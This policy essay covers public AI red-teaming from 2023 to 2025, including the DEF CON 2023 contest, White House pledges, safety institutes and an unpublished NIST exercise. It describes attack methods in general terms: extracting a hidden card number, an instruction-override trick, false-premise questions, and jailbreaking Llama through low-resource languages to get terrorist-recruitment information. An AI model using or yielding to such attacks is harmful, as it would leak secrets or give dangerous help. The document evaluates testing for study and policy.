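# One-off public events versus sustained testing in early AI safety policy

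## Public testing events, pledges and permanent testing bodies

Between 2023 and 2025, governments and AI companies responded to public worry about artificial intelligence with joint public events and commitments. Thousands of people took part in contests to make chatbots misbehave, companies signed promises at the White House, and ministers and executives announced pledges at international summits. Over the same years, a few governments, including the British and American, hired technical staff and set up offices to test successive AI models. Observers disagree about whether the contests and pledges supported this slower work or substituted for it. Defenders say they taught people what testing was and brought outsiders into it, while critics have called them theatre.

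### Models, tests and testers

The dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* used the term in October 2023 for models that matched or exceeded the most advanced then in existence, and expected the few companies with the necessary resources to build the next ones. A frontier model's abilities emerge from training and are not specified in advance, so people have to discover them by experiment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on rules for such models, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected.

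Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. People in computer security later used it for specialists who attack a network so that its owner can find the holes before a criminal does. To attack a chatbot, a tester usually writes a request that the model should refuse, reads the reply, rewords the request and tries again. The tester is trying to get past the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, the targets included a fake credit card number that the model was supposed to keep secret, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown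 University.

A successful red-teaming attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little, since another tester might have succeeded with different wording. A practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) compared red-teaming to an antigen test for Covid-19, because a positive result is probably right but a negative one leaves you unsure. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) wrote that red-teaming gives a snapshot of a model under particular conditions, but that people keep treating it as a guarantee.

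Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, when the developer can still withhold the model or fix it without users noticing. In practice, developers have fixed models rather than withheld them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, five by companies and one at DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model. If testing seldom stops a release, most of its value comes from the fixes, which outsiders can rarely see.

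A public testing event is a publicised test of AI systems, limited in time and open to outside participants. These events vary considerably in ambition. The 2023 contest at DEF CON was broadly accessible and had White House support, while CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described the following year's event as "less flashy and more procedural".

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives the case for such promises, which is that companies can try different ways of keeping them and can use one approach across countries with different laws. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the case against, which is that the company decides what safety means, judges its own performance and can revise the promise on its own. Some of the promises concern safety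 frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do at set danger levels.

A permanent testing body is an institution with its own staff, budget and tools that tests successive models. The two main examples are the UK AI Safety Institute (the "UK institute") and the US AI Safety Institute (the "US centre"). Both have since changed their names.

### Why governments depended on companies

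Repeated testing needs staff, money, methods, computing power, access to models and legal powers, and in 2023 governments had very little of this capacity. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of them a frontier AI researcher, when the investor Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the taskforce in June of that year. It described such researchers as some of the hardest people in the world to hire. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) still found in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the people able to red-team at scale worked mainly for the AI companies. Kennedy and several co-authors helped to organise public exercises, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the UK figures are consistent with it.

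Hiring solves only part of the problem, because testers also need access to the models. Most frontier models run on their developer's computers, and outsiders reach them through a chat window or a programming interface. Outsiders can use these to try prompts on a released model, but not to test an unreleased one or see what a model can do without its safeguards. Feffer and colleagues found that companies sometimes gave hand-picked experts a version without safeguards, while crowds of testers got the ordinary interface.

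No British or American law obliged a company to open its models to either one-off public events or sustained testing. The Frontier AI Taskforce relied on a promise of "deep model access" that the Prime Minister had announced on behalf of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A year later, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that both governments had included outside access in non-binding frameworks but had not required it. The taskforce wanted a neutral party to evaluate the models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", but the companies still decided whether that party got access.

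The summits and contests mattered because a government with no power to demand access could at least ask for it in public, when refusal would look bad.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and AI safety becomes a public concern | Singh and colleagues |
| June 2023 | The UK taskforce starts to build a team of AI researchers | Frontier AI Taskforce |
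| July 2023 | Companies begin to sign voluntary commitments at the White House; fifteen do so by the end of the year | *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* |
| August 2023 | Thousands of people sign up to test eight language models at DEF CON | CSET |
| October 2023 | A US executive order tells developers of powerful models to red-team them and share the results | Singh and colleagues |

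In November 2023 the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), eleven countries and the leading companies agreed there to collaborate on safety tests. That same month, the UK founded the institute and the US government announced its own centre.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governments and companies meet in Seoul, where companies make commitments on safety frameworks | *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* |
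| August 2024 | DEF CON hosts a second, more procedural contest | CSET |
| September–October 2024 | A US standards agency, NIST, joins a public red-teaming exercise; an in-person round follows | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Singapore runs a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages | Kennedy and colleagues |
| January 2025 | A new US administration revokes its predecessor's federal AI safety requirements | *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* |
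| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |

The US centre changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Public competitions continued through that year, and some shared their data with government testers. Twelve companies also published or updated safety frameworks that year.

### Complement and substitute

One activity complements another if it makes the other more likely or more useful, and substitutes for the other if it replaces it or reduces demand for it. Both terms have a technical and a political sense when applied to testing, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two senses.

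In technical terms, a public event complements a permanent tester's work if it finds faults the tester would have missed, for example in languages nobody on the staff speaks. If it finds only faults the tester already knows, it duplicates that work. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and drifted towards whatever was easy to break, so harder risks could go untested. Two of the exercises with more time and expertise ran for six or seven months before release.

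The political value of a public testing event depends on whether it raises or lowers demand for public funding and legislation. This can differ from its value as a test. A contest could find nothing new and still persuade a legislature to fund a laboratory. It could also find many problems but give the impression that no further work was needed.

Those who expect public events to complement sustained testing have three mechanisms in mind. First, events may build a constituency for testing. Someone who has broken a chatbot's safeguards in an afternoon has seen that they fail, and may want somebody to keep checking them. CSET made roughly this point after DEF CON 2023, calling such an exercise a great way to teach the public why AI needs more robust testing. Second, events may train testers. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, heard from one DEF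 CON participant that many of her peers meant to go back to college and work on generative AI. The route was more direct in the 2024 American exercise, where, according to Kennedy and colleagues, the organisers drew the testers for the in-person round from the 30 highest scorers in an online round of 457 people. Third, events may open access to models. A company that has once let strangers test its model has already dealt with the legal and software work, which ought to make a second request easier to grant. But all three benefits depend on what exists after the event. A government with no posts for testers, for example, has little use for newly trained ones.

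One argument that public events substitute for sustained testing is that they reassure regulators. Feffer and colleagues concluded that public talk of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution, and that treating it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". Another argument is that public events take up the limited attention of officials and company safety staff. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming "enjoys a lot of limelight" because anyone can grasp a shocking output. The follow-up work of measuring how often a fault occurs, and in what circumstances, is necessary but slow, and it has less public appeal.

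The most serious criticism is that a pledge gives legislators a reason to put off a statute. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warned that even good red-teaming leaves the structural gap in regulation unchanged. Delay also causes harm beyond those who signed, since voluntary governance, as *Beyond Training* (2026) puts it, sets a floor "that binds only the signatories".

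Both stories are plausible, and research on company pledges in other industries gives some support to each. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter environmental rules among voters, activists and officials. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that company announcements can raise support for legislation, depending on a person's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) suggests that results might differ because a voluntary effort makes regulation look more feasible but also makes the problem look half solved. These impressions have opposite effects on support for regulation, and which effect is stronger may vary from case to case.

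### Five signs

Since the mechanisms pull in opposite directions, each case needs checking against the record. Five signs are worth looking for.

1. New access to models. Did anyone outside the company get to test a model that they could not have tested otherwise, or test it earlier, or with its safeguards off?

2. Results that reach someone able to act, with fixes that outsiders can trace. Companies rarely told the consultants interviewed by Singh and colleagues what had become of their findings. For Majumdar and colleagues, an exercise is merely performative unless someone logs each problem, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has caused no new trouble.

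3. Repetition on later models by a comparable method. If the tasks or the scoring change each time, nobody can say whether the newer model is safer or the newer test easier.

4. Staff, tools, data or powers that outlast the event. Data can do this cheaply. One company exercise studied by Feffer and colleagues left behind a public set of 38,961 attacks, which anyone can try on another model.

5. Use of the event as an argument against stronger duties. This one counts for the substitute view, and it needs a quotation: a company or official on record citing the contest or pledge as a reason not to legislate. The mere absence of a law afterwards will not do, because most bills fail for other reasons.

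Repeated testing matters because developers keep replacing their models. Suppose a developer releases a new main model every six months, and outsiders thoroughly test the first version at release. Over two years, the test covers one of four versions, and for eighteen of the twenty-four months the public uses a model those testers never saw. With a release every three months, the test covers only one version in eight, however good it was. The developer can use the findings in training later models, so some of their value may carry over. But a fault that has gone from one version may return in another, and the only way to find out is to run the test again.

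### Before and after

Even when a case shows several of these signs, the event may not have caused them. The UK taskforce began hiring in June 2023, before the White House commitments and DEF CON, and five months before the Bletchley summit. By May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, it had grown from a single researcher to a team of more than 30. Most of that growth came after the summit, but the same government called the summit and did the hiring, and ChatGPT had given it a reason to do both.

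Selection also makes it hard to judge the effect of the pledges. The companies most willing to sign may be those that already tested their models, in which case their good conduct after signing is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Pledges and public events can also be wrongly blamed for later setbacks. A change of president explains the end of American federal requirements in January 2025 more simply than public complacency after about eighteen months of pledges and contests.

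The effect of the events can't be measured directly because there is no second 2023 without them for comparison. Some evidence is still stronger than the order of dates alone. An official may name an event as the reason for a budget line, or a tester may use access that a company first promised at a summit. Companies that signed pledges can also be compared with similar companies that did not. Experiments like those on environmental pledges give better evidence of cause because the researchers randomly choose who hears about the pledge, but they measure what people say they would support rather than what governments fund.

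## The DEF CON public red-teaming challenge of 2023

In August 2023, AI Village, one of the themed areas (called villages) at the annual DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight developers' language models misbehave. It was the largest public red-teaming event until then. The organisers had cancelled it in January because they lacked willing companies, and the companies came back only when the White House took an interest.

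### From cancellation to the White House

The idea came from Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded AI Village. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, he traces it to the August 2022 conference, where he had set up two image generators for visitors to try. Visitors tested them for racial and gender biases and much else that Cattell had not thought of, and one got an indecent picture from an innocent request for nurses. Two people who had red-teamed image models for OpenAI and Stability AI agreed with him that a DEF CON crowd could assess such models more broadly. Cattell also wanted recruits, since few people in computer security knew much about machine learning. He went for a plan to Beau Woods, who had built a DEF CON lab where hackers test medical devices with the manufacturers' cooperation.

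The plan soon came into conflict with DEF CON's code of conduct, which coaxing hate speech out of a model on site would break. The conference told Cattell to get some companies on board before asking again, and a few were interested that autumn. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and people began to publish ways around its safeguards without warning the company first. The companies' lawyers and communications staff now saw AI Village as doing the same thing, even though it was offering to coordinate the disclosure of anything it found. Cattell's friends on the technical side understood the difference but could not get their companies to agree. By the end of January 2023 no company was interested, and the organisers gave up.

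A meeting with Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the project. Carson offered to make it happen. In March, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he ran a trial in which community college students attacked an openly available model. A software bug stopped the organisers from grading anything, but the students enjoyed it and, more usefully, so did some of the policy people at the festival, including an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run an AI ethics team at Twitter and later co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, joined as the third organiser.

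Cattell says that the companies' interest picked up after the trial, so the White House was not its only source. He had been dealing with the companies' own red teams, but at the end of March he still had no firm agreement from any company. A White House announcement needed consent from the top of each company, and the companies gave it one after another in late April. On 4 May the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI would supply models. Cohere and Meta signed on later. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the event, also credits the White House with persuading the companies to take part.

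The companies gave the organisers access that would not shut down when somebody kept asking for forbidden material, with usage limits high enough for a crowd. Outsiders could not otherwise count on such access because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a person in the United States who tests a chatbot in good faith can still lose the account or face a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service. In return, the organisers agreed to hide which model was whose and not to disclose the flaws until six months after the conference. The first condition was workable because there were eight models, which made it harder to guess which one had answered. Cattell told CyberScoop, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," and the publication also expected the final report to leave out any comparison between the companies.

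### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, according to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants saw 21 challenges in random order. In one, they had to get the model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In two others, they had to make it do a sum wrongly or describe a place that does not exist. Other challenges covered political and legal misinformation, stereotypes, spying on people, and whether the model behaved worse in a language other than English. Participants submitted conversations that they thought had met a challenge, and judges decided whether to award points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

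The challenges followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of five principles for protecting the public. Chowdhury said in the press release that she led the work "in equal partnership with the LLM companies, White House, and civil society organizations". The companies therefore helped write the challenges used to test their own models. That is some reason for caution, though a weaker one because several of the challenges were embarrassing for the companies.

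Grading was hard. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, the organisers needed about one grader for every five participants, and Cattell found submissions he could not judge because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that final grades needed more than one person. One challenge at DEF CON was to get a model to call one group of people less valuable than another, and a participant got a model to rate doctors above other professions. Some judges thought this was only a remark about the social value of medicine. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought the model was ranking people, because who gets to become a doctor is not a matter of chance.

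The models also differed in their safeguards. CyberScoop found that NVIDIA's had extra protections, while at least one other was "naked", with few or no safeguards. Participants could tell that some models were easier to break than others, but not which company each one came from.

### What the participants found

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the 165,000 in the press release's headline. The messages include the models' replies, so people wrote roughly half of them. In April 2024, Humane Intelligence published the main analysis, a "transparency report" that sorted the challenges into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The table gives the number of conversations on six of the topics, from the slides, and the success rates from the transparency report, as ITPro Today reported them.

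| Challenge | Conversations | Success rate of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| Legal misinformation | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection (treating a minority and a majority inconsistently) | 191 | 40% |
| Calling a group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The models were weak on factuality. They were also poor at protecting secrets. Judges accepted more than half of the submissions on the two cybersecurity challenges where participants tried to get the card number or administrator rights at an imaginary company. The models did better when the challenge was to make them say something openly hateful.

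Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions that took a falsehood for granted worked much better. When somebody asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot wrote about the country's rich ore. The report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concludes that the best attacks looked much like ordinary use. People who mention a mistaken belief while chatting to a model may have it confirmed without trying to trick anyone. Chowdhury thought that companies and regulators should worry more about this and less about elaborate hacks. More reassuringly, the summary found that models mostly matched the tone of aggressive messages and sometimes calmed things down, but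 did not push the user further.

### How much the success rates can bear

The percentages in the table are the share of submitted conversations that the judges accepted. Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed it had succeeded. The 76% for arithmetic therefore means that when people thought they had caught a chatbot in an error, the judges agreed about three times in four, not that the chatbots got three sums out of four wrong. Over the whole contest, participants submitted 6,384 conversations and judges accepted 2,702 of them (ITPro Today mistakenly gave 2,702 as the number submitted). The accepted conversations were 42% of submissions but only 15% of all conversations.

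The slides give 45.39% rather than 42%. They also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, although the totals imply 7.8. The organisers labelled these figures as initial data, and they are too inconsistent to quote to two decimal places. The argument below does not depend on the differences.

A company or regulator would most want to know how each model did on each topic. Eight models and 21 topics make 168 combinations, with about 104 conversations for each. If a model failed in 20% of its 104 conversations on a topic, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 104), or about eight percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. But the published rates are shares of submissions, and there were only about 38 submissions per combination. That raises the margin to about 13 points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a model with a rate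 of 20% from one with a rate of 30%.

That calculation is generous because it assumes that the conversations were spread evenly. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the credit card but only 191 about overcorrection, or about 24 overcorrection conversations per model. If they submitted those at the usual rate, the judges saw about nine overcorrection submissions for each model, too few to draw conclusions from.

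The formula also treats every attempt as independent, but one person could produce several conversations, and people differed greatly in skill. The three winners together made 72 submissions, of which the judges accepted 58, or 81%. This somewhat overstates the gap in skill, because winners are selected for their success. A model that happened to be tested by better players would look worse than it was. Attempts by the same player tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margins are wider than the formula gives, but calculating how much wider would require a breakdown by person.

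Pooling the eight models gives more precise estimates. On the same assumption about submissions, the rate for excusing human rights violations is based on about 190 of them and has a margin of six points, while the margin for arithmetic is about three. Chance therefore does not explain the gap between 76% for arithmetic and 20% for human rights, though it could easily explain the difference between 20% and 24% at the bottom of the table. If the 580 failed attempts at the trick were independent, they would put its true success rate below about half a percent.

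Pooling has its own drawback, however, because the combined rate may not describe any individual model. If attacks succeeded in 10% of submissions against each of seven models and 90% against one unprotected model, and each model drew the same number of submissions, the pooled rate would be 20%. This is a plausible concern because at least one model in the contest had next to no safeguards.

### What came of the results

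The organisers had promised data for approved researchers in September 2023, a first paper with the US standards agency NIST and the Wilson Center in October, a transparency report in February 2024 and a public dataset in August. The transparency report came out about two months late. The dataset was already available by then, some months early.

Five people signed the transparency report: Victor Storchan, Ravin Kumar, Rumman Chowdhury, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and Sven Cattell. Two of them had organised the contest, and Goldfarb-Tarrant was head of safety at Cohere, which had supplied one of the models. The summary states that the authors included Cohere and Google staff, that all the partners, including the companies, saw the text in advance, and that the authors carried out the analysis independently. There is no sign that anyone distorted the results, and some are unflattering to everyone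 involved. But the report was not an outside audit, and the choice of what to omit matters more here than the material it included.

The dataset's main omission is the name of the company behind each answer. The published analysis describes this as a difficulty, along with the fact that the companies had not supplied comparable systems. Some had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided complete services with extra layers of filtering. Without company names, readers cannot distinguish a weak model from a strong one with its filters off, or check a year later whether a particular company has improved.

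The paper suggested that companies could use the dataset as a benchmark, for example to see how often a newer model refuses. This is only partly possible, because the conversations ran to more than nine messages on average. A single question is easy to put to a new model, but in a longer conversation the new model's first reply will differ from the old one's, so the participant's next message may not make sense. Cattell came to think that organisers should limit the number of turns in the easier challenges, though his reason was that this would make players try more approaches.

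No company fix can be traced to the contest, although the White House expected some. Alan Mislove, an official in its science office, wrote that August that the organisers would give the companies the data "so they can improve their LLMs". The companies may have done so without telling anyone, but Cattell's retrospective does not name any flaw that a company repaired as a result. Fixes are hard to trace partly because language models are not repaired the way other software is. "This is not a fix-it-and-move-on situation," a specialist in AI risk told Singh and colleagues. The maker of a web browser can issue a patch for a numbered flaw, and anyone can look it up. To stop a chatbot from inventing laws, a company has to adjust its training or the filters around it, and neither change leaves much of a public record.

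The contest may also have found little to fix that the companies did not already know about. Mislove wrote that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify novel risks, though he noted that the analysis was still under way. *Generative Red Team 3*, an announcement that Cattell posted on the site of his group, AI Village, in May 2025, later stated that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws", or to insights into improving the models. It added that the findings from the group's first two contests had come in formats that companies found hard to use at scale. An organiser has an incentive to praise his own event, so this admission deserves more weight than Mislove's early praise.

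The design probably contributed. Setting twenty-one topics makes it possible to compare results and award points, but it also directs people's attention to those topics. A practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed said that in red-teaming generally, testers lean on the list they are given, even when they are free to look elsewhere, and come back with more examples of what was on it.

The contest's organisers released software so that others could run such events. In 2024, Humane Intelligence based a bounty programme on the contest's dataset, paying people for finding flaws.

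### The charge of theatre

Feffer and colleagues counted DEF CON among their six exercises, but they applied the phrase "security theater" to the way people talked about red-teaming in general, not to the contest. They noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentions red-teaming eight times, but that its definition leaves open which risks a test must cover, who should do the testing, and what should happen to the results. They asked whether red-teaming was "the stuff of policy" or a vague practice better suited to rallying people.

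Besides the six exercises, they sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk that each tested for. Of these, 69 tested for risks on which people may reasonably disagree, such as hateful or offensive text. Only 19 dealt purely with failures that nobody would defend, such as leaking private data. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. The DEF CON judges' argument about doctors involved the first kind of risk. The hidden card number belongs to the second kind, which is why it was easier to score.

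They call this theatre largely because of what happens after the exercises. Only three of the six led to published, specific examples of harmful output, and none came with a full account of its costs. Accounts of repairs were vague, so a company could cite the exercise as a stamp of approval without saying what it had fixed. They also object to who does the testing, because a company's own team is unlikely to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders may recommend it but can't enforce it. The 2,244 people at DEF CON were outsiders without that power, and they were testing for a prize, not advising on a release.

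They also argued that testers with little time go where success comes easily and neglect the rest. The organisers' figures from DEF CON are consistent with this. The credit card and arithmetic challenges, which both had high success rates, accounted for 23% of all conversations, while the two least popular topics, overcorrection and false information about citizens' rights, accounted for under 3%. However, hackers might have preferred the credit card challenge to a discussion of civil rights for reasons other than ease.

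They worked from published material, so they may have missed follow-up that nobody announced. For DEF CON, the sources they list are two posts by the organisers. They credited red-teaming with exposing behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they wanted it to continue alongside audits and other evaluations, with clear rules for reporting.

Calling the contest "theatre" also implies that it calmed people who would otherwise have demanded more. The timing does not suggest that. The executive order, with its red-teaming requirement, came less than three months later, and Chowdhury welcomed it. It would be rash to credit the contest with the order, but it is hard to see the two as competing. In the critics' favour, both relied on a method that still had few agreed standards. Goldfarb-Tarrant, the Cohere safety head who later co-wrote the transparency report, told CyberScoop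 that red-teaming for language models was "super poorly defined".

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, made a related objection that same October, in a policy brief whose title describes red-teaming as "not a one-stop solution to AI harms". The brief recommended that testers start from concrete definitions of harm and also use other kinds of evaluation. Several of its authors then took part in the longer study by Singh and colleagues, who had observed the contest. That study is sympathetic and not wholly detached, because the institute's research partner, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped to host the contest.

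Their main criticism is that the public gets its say only after the company has decided what to build, with which data and for whom, so people can only report faults in the finished product. Singh and colleagues compare this to the button for flagging a post on social media, which reduces a person's objection to a category someone else has defined. A community college student at DEF CON liked the idea of opening up the testing, but she worried that participants might unknowingly give away personal information, and that behind the friendly appearance the companies were "just harvesting data".

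Developers would reply that a model is never really finished, since what people find in one version can be used to train the next. Singh and colleagues report this reply and accept that public input has some value for training, but they still consider it a very narrow kind of participation. Their view is understandable, given how little anyone can trace from this contest to a later model.

They are more positive about what the participants learned. One industry practitioner described the moment when people discover that they can make a chatbot say anything and begin to wonder whether they should trust it. A student from the contest wanted more people from Black communities to hear about such events, because children who grew up with chatbots would otherwise get a head start. A participant at a later event in Tulsa was more critical, finding it pitched far above the beginners in the room and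 comparing it to giving caviar to a baby. All of this comes from interviews, and the study does not measure what participants knew before and after, so the educational benefit is plausible but its size is unknown.

The organisers have conceded much of this. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that researchers at Humane Intelligence said public red-teaming was neither a catch-all nor a substitute for other measures, and the contest covered only text, not images, audio or video. Carson told CyberScoop that the contest was a beginning, and that testing models was "an industry waiting to be built". On that view, it is unfair to judge the event by the flaws it found, because its purpose was to show that rival companies would let a crowd test their models side by side. The companies did allow this, at least when the White House asked them to.

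AI Village still claims that crowds are good at finding flaws. When it announced its 2025 contest, it wrote that "a large crowd of people working together creatively" can do better than a few experts. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic made a similar point at the 2023 event, saying that a company cannot red-team at scale with its own staff. The 2023 results cannot show whether crowds do better than experts, because no team of experts attacked the same eight models under the same conditions. For the 2024 contest, AI Village dropped the fixed list of challenges and asked people to look for any gap between a model's behaviour and its documentation. It reported that this time participants found new failures.

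## The US government's 2024 red-teaming exercise and its unpublished report

In October 2024, fourteen months after the DEF CON contest, a few dozen people spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Rumman Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, ran the exercise with a US government agency. The participants had to look for faults in the products and judge whether the agency's own list of AI risks was useful to testers. They found 139 new ways to make the products misbehave, and parts of the list were too vague for them to apply. The agency did not publish the report, and the results became public only when the magazine WIRED wrote about them in 2025.

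### NIST and its ARIA programme

The agency was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurement methods that companies and other agencies can adopt, but it is not a regulator. As NIST (2024) explained that May, it tests only the AI systems that their owners submit. This keeps it neutral, but a company with something to hide can avoid its tests.

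NIST launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on 28 May 2024, partly in response to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order had told NIST to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI. NIST expected ARIA to inform the work of the US centre. ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, that the programme was for research, not oversight or certification.

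ARIA examines an AI application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators give it a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with the ones they expected. This is easy to repeat, but it reveals little about what people will do with the application. Red-teaming brings in people who try to break it, and field testing brings in people who use it for ordinary purposes. NIST conceded in *AI Evaluations* (2024), a fact sheet on the programme, that red-teaming gives no direct evidence of how an application behaves in regular use. For example, a tester who spends an hour getting a chatbot to recommend peanuts to someone with an allergy has shown that the chatbot can make this mistake, but not that it does so when people use it to plan dinner.

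### From an open call to a conference room

Humane Intelligence and NIST gave anyone in the United States until 9 September 2024 to sign up for an online round, according to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024). Participants attacked three language models in scenarios where they had to make a television guide give away plots, a meal planner ignore dietary needs and a travel adviser invent places. Each trivial-sounding task stood in for something more serious. In the instructions, which NIST (2025) later published, a plot spoiler represents any information that a system should not reveal, such as private data. Excessive caution also counted as a failure, so a television guide broke the rules if it refused to name an actor's other shows.

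The top 30 went on to the second round, at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). One of them, who has a PhD in the humanities, described the event in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*. At the conference, the blogger met staff from NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office. The blogger was struck that developers now had to worry about a humanities scholar breaking their models.

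For this round, the organisers asked companies to donate access to AI products for office work. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, the four targets were Meta's openly available language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now owned by Cisco. None came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although all three had supplied models to DEF CON when the White House asked. An open call may carry less weight than a White House request, or the restriction to office products may have put some developers off.

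The organisers split the testers into two teams. The testers had to make the products misbehave in ways that fell under six categories of risk, including disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional bonds between people and chatbots. They then had to assess how well each category worked as a guide for red-teaming. The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's 2024 supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

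### What the testers found

Testers got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A company's own testers may not speak some of these languages. Testers also got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. The total of 139 is harder to interpret because it counts methods, not attempts, and so gives no failure rate. It also combines results from a chatbot, a video generator and a security tool. Still, it amounts to four or five new methods for each of the 30 invited testers, which is a respectable result for two days.

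For NIST, the finding about the risk categories mattered more. Fixing Llama was Meta's job, and Meta would replace that version before long, but the categories were NIST's own product. Any organisation that follows AI 600-1 adopts its definitions, including the bad ones. Suppose one team of testers counts a chatbot's affectionate sign-off as encouraging an unhealthy bond, while another counts only declarations of love. From the same 100 conversations, the first team might report 20 failures and the second 5. If a newer model has 10 failures, it looks better than the old one when compared with the first team's result and worse when compared with the second's. Running more tests does not help, because the teams disagree about what to count.

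NIST had similar trouble with much simpler rules. In ARIA's pilot evaluation, annotators read conversations and marked whether the application had broken a rule, such as the ban on spoilers. They answered "unable to determine" 111 of the 741 times they reached this question, or 15%. When they gave a definite answer, they found that the application had broken the rule 29% of the time. In a second set of answers, which NIST labels "calibrated", the share was 18%. Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to read a question, so a shared definition may explain part of the difference. However, the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

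The organisers were inclined to expect the result about the categories. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exercise was partly meant to address the criticism that popular lists of AI risks are too general for most tests. NIST wrote AI 600-1 as a guide to managing risk, not as a marking scheme, and a list meant for every industry has to be fairly broad. But a standards body can rewrite a vague definition, and to do that it needs to hear from people who have tried to use it on real products.

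### Why the report stayed unpublished

NIST said in May 2024 that its evaluation results "are made publicly available", even when participants choose to remain anonymous. Yet it did not publish the finished report on the CAMLIS exercise, and both NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment on it. A year after the exercise, Kennedy and colleagues still attributed it to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios had named NIST before it began. They call the results scientifically significant, but their paper contains none of the figures.

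All the explanations for why the report was not published come from unnamed people. Several told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If that is right, officials were guessing at what their next superiors would dislike and may not have been ordered to suppress anything. The phrase "political pressure" in The Decoder's headline could describe either case. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction.

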